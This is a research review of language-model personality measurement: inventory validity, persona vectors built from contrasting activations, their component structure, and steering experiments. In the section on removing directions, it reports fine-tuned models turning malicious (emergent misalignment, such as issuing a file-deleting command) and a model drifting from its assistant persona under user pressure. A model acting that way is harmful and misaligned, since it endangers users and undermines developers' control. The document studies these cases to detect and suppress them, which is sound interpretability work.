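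The same limit applies to the factors. With 25 respondents, two unrelated statements will correlate beyond .40 in either direction about one time in twenty, and 240 statements form 28,680 pairs. Contreras kept statements with loadings of at least .40, so some may load on a factor only by chance. The second 15 runs could not reveal this because they came from the same 25 models. Leaving out one developer at a time was a better check. Most factors held up, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (a congruence of .61). "Replicable" here means that the same models give the same pattern again, which does not show that new models would.

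Contreras suspects that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behaviour match. But Contreras also found that statements and described situations about the same characteristic ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07. The gap may therefore lie between any two formats, not specifically between what models report about themselves and what they do.

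The systems' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with ratings from language models but at only .18 with ratings from people. Researchers often use language models in place of human raters, which here would have made the self-reports seem fairly accurate. The difference between the correlations was only just significant (p = .04), so the comparison needs repeating with more models.

These results do not necessarily contradict the correlation of .67 that Serapio-García and colleagues found between inventory scores and posts, because their correlation was across prompts within a model, while Contreras's was across models without assigned roles. Prompting a model to be extremely cautious makes both its inventory answers and its other replies more cautious, but this does not show that, among models without such a prompt, those with more cautious answers also behave more cautiously.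 Borsboom and colleagues warned against the reverse inference, from differences between people to processes within one person.

### Which standard to apply

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, think that critics hold models to the wrong standard. They want to use models to simulate participants in social experiments, and they set aside the question of a model's own personality. They point out that inventories often fail strict tests of invariance even between human cultures. In one study of several countries, the CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below .90. A simulation can hardly be expected to resemble people more closely than people in different countries resemble one another. They consider confirmatory factor analysis too fine a test for the field's present needs, because every current model fails it and it cannot show whether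 one simulation is closer to human data than another.

They propose comparing how average trait scores change with age in simulated and real populations. When the simulated people were described in more detail, their scores became more stable and easier to tell apart, and the age trends came closer to the human ones. This is useful to anyone who wants realistic participants, but the test is lenient, because a model could reproduce the averages from stereotypes of young and old people and still get the relations between traits wrong. Prompted models sometimes reproduce those relations too, as they did when Liu and colleagues had them fill in questionnaires on behalf of real people.

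This reply supports using inventories to check a performance, but it gives little support to the claim that the model behind the performance has traits of its own. Bai and colleagues do not make that claim. Meyer and colleagues are more sceptical, but they do not conclude that models have no dispositions either. Statements about enjoying parties presuppose a body and a social life, so an inventory may miss whatever stable tendencies a model does have. Contreras's study weakens that explanation because its statements were about things that chatbots do. However, its comparison with behaviour covered only 25 models and used only the statements they were asked to rate.

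Lin applies a stricter criterion, which Borsboom and two colleagues set out in 2004. A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A model may agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in people involves a lasting self and a body that can come to harm. Lin therefore recommends looking for computational analogues, which are model states that play a similar role to the human trait but aren't assumed to be the same thing.

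An instruction to be extremely talkative may change one internal quantity on which all of a model's sociable answers depend, or the model may apply the instruction separately to each statement. Both would give the same scores and the same Cronbach's alpha, so prompts alone can't distinguish them. Researchers have to examine the activations between the prompt and the answer.

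## How persona directions are built and how they are arranged, 2023 to 2026

To find a direction for a trait such as talkativeness, researchers usually record a model's activations when it is told to be talkative and subtract its activations under the opposite instruction. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes three methods from 2023 that built directions from contrasting prompts or responses: Activation Addition, Representation Engineering and Contrastive Activation Addition. Another approach uses sparse dictionaries, which extract many directions at once. For character traits, many researchers now follow a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* in July 2025.

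### From a trait word to a direction

The method starts with a trait's name and a short description. For *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then had a language model write five pairs of system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), forty questions and a scoring guide for each end of each Big Five trait. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes a template for this step. Its example trait is "impolite", with one prompt calling for harsh replies and the other for respectful ones. The template also includes an instruction to write questions that do not mention the trait. One of the paper's own questions is about people who take credit for others' work, because a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer it differently.

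The model under study answers half of the questions under each prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing. Five prompts and twenty questions give 100 combinations on each side. A second language model, the judge, scores every response from 0 to 100. Following Chen's group, Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, kept a response only if it scored at least 50 both for the intended trait and for coherence. The persona direction is then

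v = (average of h over responses with the trait) − (average of h over responses with the opposite)

where *h* is the activation at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of a response.

This gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. Feng and colleagues used the one where the vector worked best, while Wu and Henriksson used one layer near the middle of each model for all seven of their traits. Choosing the best-performing layer produces a more effective vector, but it also biases later tests in the vector's favour if they use the same questions.

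Suppose a model's activations consist of only three numbers, which average (3, 2, 1) when it writes as an outgoing person and (1, 0, 1) when it writes as a reserved one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction, (2, 2, 0). The third number cancels because it is the same on both sides. The model answers the same questions under both prompts because whatever the topic contributes to the activations should then cancel too.

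The direction also depends on what researchers subtract. Geng and colleagues report that Chen's group contrasted each trait with a neutral state, but the other accounts of the method describe a contrast with the trait's opposite. If neutral responses averaged (1, 1, 1) in the example, subtracting them would give (2, 1, 0), which points in a different direction from (2, 2, 0).

### What else the subtraction keeps

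Subtraction removes only what the two sides share. Suppose the first number in the example tracks sociability and the second tracks response length, because outgoing characters write more. The squared length of the vector (2, 2, 0) is 2² + 2² = 8, and half of that comes from response length, not the trait. A long reserved reply, at (1, 2, 1), would fall halfway from reserved to outgoing along this direction.

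Collecting more responses would only measure the same mixture more precisely. Researchers could instead compare outgoing and reserved replies of equal length. For some traits, though, they would first have to decide what the trait includes, because length confounds a measure of kindness but is part of what people mean by "talkative".

*From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) found that the tokens that most strongly activated an internal feature it associated with conscientiousness were mainly full stops. The feature might respond only to tidy punctuation, but it might still be related to conscientiousness, because a model may gather information about a whole sentence at its final full stop. *Your LLM, Your Style* raises the general question of whether persona directions encode a pattern of behaviour or only the form of output through which a trait shows.

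A poorly matched comparison can introduce many unwanted differences besides length. In *Personality Vector* (2025), Sun, Baek and Kim subtracted the parameters of an ordinary model from those of one trained to show a trait, rather than using activations. When they reversed the resulting vectors, the trait scores moved as intended, but the model also began to answer with disclaimers about having no feelings. They concluded that every vector included general conversational habits along with its trait.

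The judge is another source of error. Geng and colleagues had 100 responses labelled by four people who did not know which end of a trait each response had been prompted to show. Among the responses the judge had accepted, the human labels matched the prompted end for 79 per cent, were ambiguous for 15 per cent and indicated the opposite end for 6 per cent. If ambiguous responses lie halfway between the two ends and both ends have the same error rates, the trait part of the vector shrinks to .79 − .06 = .73 of the length it would have without these errors, but keeps its direction. Systematic errors would do more damage. For example, if the judge rated responses with exclamation marks as friendlier, it would select more of them, and the vector would partly represent exclamation marks.

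Some traits are hard to turn into vectors because the model refuses to act them out. When Geng and colleagues named only the trait in the prompt, they got enough clear responses for 255 of 402 scales. Of the 54 scales with a harmful end, 18 lacked enough examples of that end. When the researchers also named a fictional character, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning", they got usable vectors for 385 scales, including all 54 with a harmful end.

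A trait vector built from a pair of named characters also picks up their other distinctive features. Vectors for the same trait from different pairs had a median correlation of only .595, compared with about zero for vectors of different traits, so much of each vector reflects the characters rather than the trait. Averaging over five pairs cancels most of this character-specific content. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which also explains why a ten-item scale can have a high alpha, two such averages should correlate at about 5 × .595 / (1 + 4 × .595) = .88.

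### Which words get a direction

Like the psychologists who worked from the dictionary, language model researchers must choose which traits to study. Many choose a handful that matter for safety or style. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for instance, covers four: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, with references to the research literature. Lu and colleagues developed a list of 240 traits with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Geng and colleagues began with about 500 crowd-sourced scales from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters.

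| Decision | Human trait research | Persona directions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the words come from | Allport and Odbert copied 17,953 from a dictionary | Lu and colleagues got 240 from a language model; Geng and colleagues used scales from a website |
| Which words to leave out | Norman removed obscure words, physique, and pure praise or blame | Geng and colleagues removed age, physique, occupation and religion, but kept praise and blame |
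| What to do with synonyms | Cattell gave each group of synonyms one place | Both long lists keep words with similar meanings |
| What the opposite is | Raters can judge two words separately, and the correlation shows whether they are opposites | Someone writes the opposite into the prompts in advance |
| What varies | People | Instructions to one model |

Under the lexical hypothesis, psychologists had reason to expect the dictionary to cover the differences that matter to people. There is less reason to expect this of a list written by a language model, since nobody knows what Claude omitted. Lu and colleagues wanted traits that someone could display in conversation, so their list includes many words for ways of talking or writing, such as "concise", "rhetorical" and "metaphorical". Analyzing such a list will make style look like a major part of personality.

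Writing a trait's opposite in advance also assumes that the two traits are opposed, which psychologists could test. Feng and colleagues oppose "inventive" to "consistent" and "compassionate" to "self-interested". But a novelist who works every morning from six to noon is both inventive and consistent. Rating many people on both words would show how common this combination is, but a prompt that treats the words as opposites rules it out.

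### How far the Big Five directions overlap

A psychologist who extracts factors from correlations can rotate the axes freely, whereas each persona direction is fixed by its own pair of prompts, so the angle between two directions is a finding. Researchers still make an arbitrary choice when they word the prompts.

Feng and colleagues describe their ten vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but the vectors for opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosine similarities. This is partly a consequence of the method, because an "outgoing" vector computed as outgoing minus reserved and a "solitary" vector computed as solitary minus sociable will point in nearly opposite directions in any model. More surprisingly, "nervous" and "careless" had a positive similarity. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text often describes anxious people as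 inattentive. Another possibility is that both vectors point away from the calm, careful way an assistant normally writes.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that its Big Five directions were "neither orthogonal nor independent", and that agreeableness and openness overlapped notably. When the researchers forced the directions to be at right angles, they became less effective, so the overlapping part had contributed to their effect.

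Frising and Balcells found little overlap between their directions, probably because they used regression instead of subtraction. Subtraction keeps every average difference between outgoing and reserved characters, including any difference in reply length. Regression can give little weight to features that don't improve the prediction, which may include length if some reserved characters also write long replies. If only outgoing characters write long replies, neither method can separate length from extraversion. The apparent independence of the Big Five inside a model therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

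### What a component of trait vectors summarises

Researchers can run a principal component analysis on hundreds of vectors. The vectors for "calm", "petty", "poetic" and so on take the place of the people in a questionnaire study. The first component is the direction in activation space along which these vectors differ most, so it summarises what many of the words have in common.

The share of variance an axis accounts for depends on which words are on the list. Suppose again that "talkative" and "silent" lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and "anxious" and "calm" at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each axis then accounts for half of the variance. Now, without changing the model, add "outgoing" and "sociable" at (1, 0) and "reserved" and "withdrawn" at (−1, 0). The squared distances add up to 6 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the first axis now accounts for 75 per cent of the variance.

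Lu and colleagues analysed roles as well as traits. Three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, played 275 roles, including "consultant", "jester" and "ghost". In each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and subtracted the average over all roles. Explaining 70 per cent of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

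The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above .92 between any two of them. Roles such as "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" lay at one end, and roles such as "bard" and "ghost" at the other. The Assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for a role, lay almost at the evaluator end of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first component as how similar a role is to the Assistant.

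Their procedure helped produce this result. A judge sorted the responses into those that fully played a role and those in which the model still called itself an AI, and a role with enough of both kinds contributed two vectors. "Robot", for example, could appear once as a full performance and once as an AI with some robotic qualities. A set of vectors with many such pairs will vary in how much the model sounds like the Assistant, whatever else varies. The procedure did not favor the later components in this way, and they matched less well across models. The third component was moderately similar in Qwen and Llama (.56), but Gemma's was almost unrelated to either.

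The trait vectors are a useful check, because Lu and colleagues built them from opposed prompts and did not split them in this way. Gemma and Qwen needed 4 components to reach 70 per cent of the variance, and Llama needed 7. The words nearest the ends of the first three were:

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | methodical, calm / edgy, whimsical | calm, solemn / mercurial, edgy | diplomatic, supportive / flippant, impulsive |
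| Second | literal, efficient / charismatic, curious | literal, materialist / rhetorical, eloquent | reserved, dispassionate / rhetorical, dramatic |
| Third | improvisational, accommodating / dominant, arrogant | benevolent, forgiving / esoteric, cynical | casual, chill / technical, bombastic |

These components do not match the Big Five. "Conscientious" is near the same end of the first component in all three models, with "calm" beside it in two and "supportive" in the third, so the component combines parts of conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. Factor analyses of people's Big Five scores often group these three traits as well. Developers also try to give an assistant these traits, which is how Lu and colleagues explain the component. The second component looks partly like a difference in style. In Gemma, "concise" is also near the literal end and "exploratory" near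 the other, so response length may contribute to it, as in the three-number example.

A model whose vectors reduce to a few components does not necessarily have a simple personality. Each vector averages hundreds of responses, which removes most of the chance variation that remains in one person's questionnaire, so percentages of variance from vectors and from questionnaires are not comparable. The role components also accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across 18,777 replies from real chats. The rest probably reflected the content and grammar of the replies. Beckmann and Butlin still consider the space of roles constrained enough to have a structure worth studying.

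Lu and colleagues also ran the finished Gemma's role-playing responses through the version that had only been pre-trained. The first three components were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of .93, .87 and .83, and they infer that the axes probably come from pre-training. Because both versions processed the same text, the result shows that they represent it similarly, but not that the pre-trained version would play the roles the same way if it wrote the responses itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives the inference some support, because it extracted vectors for its four traits from models still in pre-training.

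### A comparison with people's impressions

Lu and colleagues named their components by looking at the words. Geng and colleagues compared the arrangement of trait vectors with human ratings from 3.4 million online sessions, in which volunteers placed fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". They correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters, so two scales correlate if the same characters score high on both. They then built a vector for each scale from the activations of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and correlated every pair of vectors. Two vectors correlate if moving from one end of each scale to the other changes the activations in similar ways.

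With 385 scales, each table has 73,920 correlations. The two sets correlated at .77. When the researchers shuffled the scale labels in one table 10,000 times, no shuffled version came close to .77. Agreement was highest for scales such as "bitter" to "sweet" and lowest for scales that mean little for most characters, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi".

Synonyms could explain part of the match, because nearly interchangeable words such as "kind" and "caring" will be close in both tables even if other pairs don't match. Geng and colleagues therefore linked all scales that correlated at .8 or more in the human ratings, positively or negatively, and left out every pair within the same linked group. Across the remaining 58,623 pairs, the two tables still correlated at .71. This rules out near-synonyms as the main explanation, but not D'Andrade's wider point, because two scales can overlap in meaning without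 being interchangeable.

The choice of characters is a more serious problem. For each end of a scale, the prompts named the five characters whom human raters had placed nearest to that end. If the same characters rank highest on both "kind" and "warm", the two vectors will be similar because they come partly from the same role-plays. Geng and colleagues write that the method supplies no information about how traits relate, but these names introduce some from the human ratings. They also ran a version that named only the trait. On the 220 scales for which both versions worked, the match was .78 with characters and .64 without. The .64 is the fairer estimate, and it is still high.

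The first two components accounted for 59 per cent of the variance among the 385 vectors, and the third for less than 10 per cent. Scales such as "knowledgeable" to "ignorant" and "precise" to "vague" were prominent on the first, and "warm" to "cold" and "forgiving" to "vengeful" on the second. The two components resemble the intellectual and social axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in 1968, when students sorted trait words. Psychologists now usually call these axes competence and warmth.

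This is evidence about how people form impressions. It is less relevant to the Big Five, because the list keeps scales of plain praise and blame, such as "pure" to "debased", and because Geng and colleagues interpreted the two largest components without rotating them.

Two random halves of the raters gave almost identical tables (.998), so the impressions are widely shared. But neither table contains any real person's behaviour, so the match cannot show whether the impressions are correct. Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language, which does not answer D'Andrade's question.

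They tested whether the vectors apply to new text by taking quoted lines from 256 characters whom the prompts had not named and measuring how closely the activations matched each vector. For the typical character, the profile correlated at .33 with the human ratings. The lines contained almost no trait words, so the model was not simply matching vocabulary, though it may have recognised some famous lines and their speakers. In one failure, Little John, Robin Hood's loyal companion, came out cold and selfish because the vectors picked up his blunt speech, while people also judge him by what he does for his friends.

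Geng and colleagues describe their comparison as "structural and not causal". The angle between two trait vectors may match the angle between the corresponding human impressions even if later layers use neither vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* likewise describes single vectors as a summary of the representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

### Trait scores from activations

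If a direction runs from reserved to outgoing, a model's position along it could serve as an extraversion score and replace the questionnaire. Ma and colleagues proposed this in 2026. They collect average activations under a prompt for the trait, a prompt for its opposite and a neutral prompt, and calculate how far the neutral average lies along the line:

position = (neutral − opposite) · v / (v · v)

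The dot means that one multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. A judge also scores the responses under the two extreme prompts, which turns the position into a score:

score = judge's score for the opposite + position × (judge's score for the trait − judge's score for the opposite)

If the direction is again (2, 2, 0), the reserved average is (1, 0, 1), and the neutral average is (1.5, 1.5, 1), subtracting the reserved average from the neutral one gives (0.5, 1.5, 0). The position is then (0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 2) / 8 = .50. If the judge gave 10 to the reserved responses and 90 to the outgoing ones, the score is 10 + .50 × 80 = 50. But if the second number in each average tracks response length, the model is only a quarter of the way from reserved to outgoing in sociability, which would give a score of 30. The other 20 points come from the length of its replies.

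Ma and colleagues' main result is that scores from their new activation method are stable. They tested three small open models with ten versions of the prompts for each method, and the activation scores varied least for every trait and model. For Qwen 2.5 7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across versions was 2.5 points with activations, compared with 10.5 on the IPIP's 50 statements, 12.8 on a 120-item inventory, and 15.3 when a judge scored free responses.

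A stable measurement can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads 60 kilograms. The four methods put Qwen's extraversion at 47.5, 66.7, 58.8 and 42.9, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. The methods also rank the models differently, with Llama 3 8B scoring above Qwen on both questionnaires and the activations but well below it on the judged responses.

Separate evidence suggests that positions along such directions follow the prompt. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write system prompts that expressed each trait at five levels, and the scores from activations rose roughly linearly with the level. This is a useful check that the direction registers a described trait, but it provides little evidence about a model that has received no description, which is the case Ma and colleagues want to measure.

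Their list of limitations covers several of these points. The judge may be biased, and the directions for different traits overlap, although part of their mathematical argument assumes that the Big Five directions are at right angles. The neutral activations may lie off the line between the extremes, in which case the calculation ignores whatever makes them different from both. The method also needs access to activations, which outsiders do not have for closed models.

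Scores are also hard to compare across models, because each model has its own line. Suppose two models write identical neutral replies, both 4 units from the reserved extreme. The outgoing extreme is 10 units from the reserved one for the first model and 20 for the second, which exaggerates the role more. The neutral replies are then .4 and .2 of the way along their lines. If the judge gives both outgoing performances the maximum of 100 and both reserved ones 0, the models score 40 and 20 for extraversion, although their ordinary replies are the same. The scores are therefore better suited to tracking one model under different prompts than to ranking several models.

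## What steering shows about persona directions as causes, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can measure how far a model's activations lie along a persona direction, and they can also move the activations along it and see what the model writes. Psychologists can't raise Anna's extraversion on its own and watch what she does on Friday. A language model can answer the same question twice, once as usual and once with a persona direction added to its activations. Any systematic difference between the answers is then a change within one system, as when someone puts on platform shoes and reaches a higher shelf.

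Steering usually means replacing the activation *h* at a chosen layer with

h + α × v

where *v* is the persona direction and α sets the strength. Take the direction (2, 2, 0) again, with reserved replies at (1, 0, 1) and outgoing ones at (3, 2, 1). If α is 1, a reserved activation lands exactly on the outgoing average. A neutral activation at (1.5, 1.5, 1) is already halfway there, so it lands at (3.5, 3.5, 1), half a vector beyond the outgoing average. Researchers scale their vectors differently, so the same α can be a gentle push in one study and a violent one in another.

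If a direction is the common cause of a trait's behaviours, adding it should produce the trait, and removing it should stop the trait where it arises unprompted. The activation's position along the direction, called its projection, should predict behaviour when nobody intervenes. When the projection is held constant, the behaviours should no longer correlate.

### Adding the direction

Feng and colleagues tried each of their ten Big Five vectors on questions they had kept for testing. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait. These are some of the scores at four strengths:

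| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores for "outgoing" and "nervous" rise with each increase in steering strength (α), as expected of a cause. "Calm" and "dependable" have no room to rise because the unsteered model already shows both traits. "Self-interested" barely moves even at α = 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A direction can therefore control one end of a trait much better than the other.

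A judge may reward a manner of speaking, so decisions are useful evidence too. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built an altruism vector from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, then used it to steer the model in economic games. In the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give to someone else, the model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. In the reasons it gave, the word "kind" went from appearing once in fifty answers to about once per answer, and "utility" almost disappeared.

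Any large vector might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so a good experiment also tests a random one. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, did this with six occupational roles, including a cashier and a corporate lawyer. They built each role's vector by subtracting the activations under the model's default prompt from those under a prompt that assigned the role. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the vector raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3 to 32.0 per cent, while a random vector of the same size had no detectable effect. A judge asked to identify which of the six roles the model was playing was right 37 per cent of the time with steering and 17 per cent without it, the rate expected by chance.

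The same procedure barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The gain was 7 percentage points when the model always picked the most probable token, and undetectable when it sampled tokens at random. Yet Llama's vectors were as reproducible as Qwen's. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role 30 times, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's average. A vector for writing in French, built the same way, also steered Qwen but not Llama, so the problem was not limited to roles. Runjin Chen's group had steered the same Llama model using vectors that contrast a trait with its opposite, so the problem may be how Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built theirs. A vector can therefore represent a prompt consistently and distinctively but still give researchers little control over the model.

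A prompt can also override steering. Frising and Balcells gave Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five sociable and five unsociable, and had it choose the five that suited it best. Steering along their extraversion direction moved its choices from one set to the other. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, its choices matched the description however hard they steered. In open-ended answers, they saw little effect from steering. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added theirs at every step after it. The description had an advantage because it remained available through attention as the model generated its answer.

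Vectors also combine. Feng and colleagues rewrote a 44-item inventory as described situations and had a judge score the steered model's responses. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness, while adding "outgoing" and subtracting "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. This helps anyone designing a character, but it is weak evidence that the two traits are separate causes. Small changes to a complicated system usually have effects that roughly add up, whatever the changes are, because a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

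### Removing it

Some models have turned malicious without being asked to, which makes them good subjects for testing the effect of removing a persona direction. In 2025 several groups fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. The examples covered something narrow, such as insecure computer code, but the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model from a study by Dunefsky and Cohan that had learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and that chose Hitler when asked about dinner guests.

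Wang and colleagues compared such a model with the version from before fine-tuning. Among the internal features that had changed most, the dominant one was a direction for a toxic persona. Chen's group first built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) from contrasting prompts, then found that they could use these vectors to predict and control the changes that fine-tuning produced. According to Beckmann and Butlin, both groups could cause the misbehaviour by adding a direction and suppress it by subtracting one.

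Suppressing a trait is better evidence than producing one, because the suppressed trait had appeared without a prompt that called for it. It still doesn't prove that the direction caused the trait. Aspirin stops headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, a strong enough push towards politeness might suppress malice whatever its source.

A fairer test returns the projection to its ordinary level instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting the whole vector (2, 2, 0) from an outgoing activation at (3, 2, 1) overshoots the neutral average and gives the reserved one. Subtracting half of it gives (2, 1, 1), which has the same projection as the neutral average and leaves the component perpendicular to the direction unchanged.

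Lu and colleagues did something similar with the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. In one conversation, the model's activations drifted away from the Assistant end as a user gradually got it to talk about its own experience, until it claimed to be conscious. The researchers then capped the drift by moving the activations back only when their projection onto the direction crossed a threshold, and the model no longer claimed to be conscious.

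Beckmann and Butlin then edited only the intermediate results that a model stores for each token it processes. Attention retrieves these results when the model writes later tokens. In a conversation of the same kind with Qwen 3 32B, they shifted the stored results by about 15 per cent towards the Assistant, in 16 of the layers and only for tokens the model had already written. The words of the conversation stayed the same. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited one always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions, a judge's average rating of how far the model had moved away from the Assistant fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The model therefore took its persona from both the words and its earlier activations. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary.

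Ordinary traits are harder to remove. The unsteered model in Feng and colleagues' table is dependable, compassionate and calm, and subtracting the vector once lowered its scores for these traits to 68.9, 71.8 and 54.8. The traits may have persisted because the model has other ways to produce them or because the steering was too weak. Stronger steering can have the opposite effect. When Sun and Zhang steered against altruism, their model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that it offered more money in two of the games. They suspect that selfishness has its own direction and is not simply the reverse of altruism.

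### Predicting without intervening

Even if adding and removing a direction both change behaviour as expected, ordinary differences in behaviour could have another source. Sun and Zhang therefore also compared prompts without altering the activations. Five prompts urged the model to be altruistic, five urged it to look after itself, and a further condition had no such instruction. The altruistic prompts raised both the judge's ratings and the projection onto the altruism vector, and projections were larger in games where these prompts drew higher ratings. The selfish prompts had little effect on ratings or projections, either because the model was already selfish by default or because the vector does not capture selfishness.

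A projection of this kind is averaged over the tokens of the reply, so it will be high when the model writes generous words, whether or not it led the model to choose them. A measurement taken before the reply begins is more informative. Frising and Balcells took one at the last token of the prompt in their test with adjectives, but the adjectives were instructions on how to behave, so the projection may only have reflected those instructions. A stronger test would use prompts that don't mention the trait and check whether the projection at the last prompt token predicts which replies are sociable.

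In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the drift from the Assistant only while the model was writing. The cap kept the model's replies near the Assistant end but barely changed the projection while the model was reading the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user while reading their messages. If so, averaging over all the tokens in a conversation would mix the two speakers' personalities.

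A projection can also detect information about a role in a model's activations even if the role makes little difference to what the model writes. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues asked questions outside a role's field, at most 35 per cent of the answers fully expressed the role, even with a role prompt. Vectors built from such answers still matched the right role for all six roles in Qwen and five of the six in Llama.

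### Holding the projection fixed

Psychologists can't hold a person's extraversion constant because they can't observe it, but researchers can read a model's projection onto a persona direction exactly and fix it. In their main experiments, Feng and colleagues, Sun and Zhang, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues varied the projection, but none held it fixed to see whether a trait's separate behaviours were still correlated.

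One way to run this test needs no steering. A model could play several hundred characters, and researchers could count its invitations to each listener and its questions. Suppose that the two counts correlate at .56 across characters. If the projection correlates with them at .8 and .7, nothing remains once it is held constant, because .8 × .7 = .56. If it correlates with them at only .64 and .56, the partial correlation is

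(.56 − .64 × .56) / √((1 − .64²) × (1 − .56²)) = .32

and something other than the projection also links the two behaviours. The researchers should count invitations and questions in separate conversations. Within one reply, an invitation can itself lead to a question ("Come on Friday! Do you like dancing?"), and the two would then correlate however well the researchers controlled the projection. This is the kind of direct influence that Cramer and colleagues proposed for human habits.

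Researchers could also set the projection to the same value at every token, whichever character the model was playing, and see whether invitations and questions still rose and fell together. If they did, the characters would be affecting both through something other than the projection.

A direction could fail this test and pass the other three. In a hypothetical model, three separate mechanisms in the later layers turn the first number in the activation into invitations, the second into exclamation marks and the third into questions. Outgoing prompts raise all three numbers by 2, so the persona direction is (2, 2, 2). Adding it produces all three behaviours, subtracting it removes them, and the projection predicts them. But the activations (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same projection and produce different behaviour. At (3, 0, 0) the model sends many invitations and asks no questions,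 while at (1, 1, 1) it shows a little of all three behaviours, so the direction only summarises three causes. If the model used the sum of the numbers instead, both activations would produce the same replies.

Steering can affect a model's words and choices differently. Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness, and adding it made the model's answers sound more forgiving in every game, but its choices became less forgiving in several of them. After a partner had betrayed it in the Trust Game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30. The mismatch was milder for altruism. In a game about making amends, ratings of altruism tripled between steering strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half.

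If one variable drove both words and choices, steering along it should have moved both in the same direction. A defender of that view could reply that a small first payment is a sensible way to restore trust. The choice would then be forgiving, and the researchers' measure would be wrong. That reply is plausible for the Trust Game, but it shows how much the test depends on deciding beforehand which behaviours belong to the trait.

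### What else steering changes

Steering can push activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) had pairs of steered agents talk to each other for ten turns. Human raters correctly identified the agent with more of the relevant trait in 78.5 per cent of their judgements, where guessing would give 50. They rated the naturalness of the conversations at only 20.2 out of 100, compared with 74.4 when the agents were given their personalities in a prompt. The prompted agents were nearly as easy to tell apart (73.3 per cent). Weaker steering might have sounded more natural, but these figures show that a trait can be easy to recognise even when the conversation sounds unnatural. At extreme steering strengths, Sun and Zhang's model sometimes switched between English and Chinese, or gave reasons that did not fit its choice.

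The effects of steering also vary. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which steering worked for some inputs, behaviours and models but not for others, and a 2026 study in which its effect weakened over ten turns of conversation. Researchers disagree about whether they can tell in advance which vectors will work. Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that vectors steer better if the examples used to build them are consistent and well separated, but Bas and Novak found that year that separation did not predict success. In the Llama results, vectors built from well-separated examples hardly steered the model.

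Vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. If later layers use only the first number in an activation, adding (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) or (2, −5, 3) changes the replies in the same way. Something similar happened with the role vectors. Between 36 and 84 per cent of each vector's squared length lay along a direction that all six roles shared. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues removed this shared part, and the remainder still gave 16.9 of the original 22.8 points of improvement in Qwen. The cosine similarity between the original vector and the remainder is the square root of the share of squared length that remains, so it lies between .4 and .8. Two different vectors therefore had much the same effect, and the success of either one is no reason to call it the model's own variable for the role.

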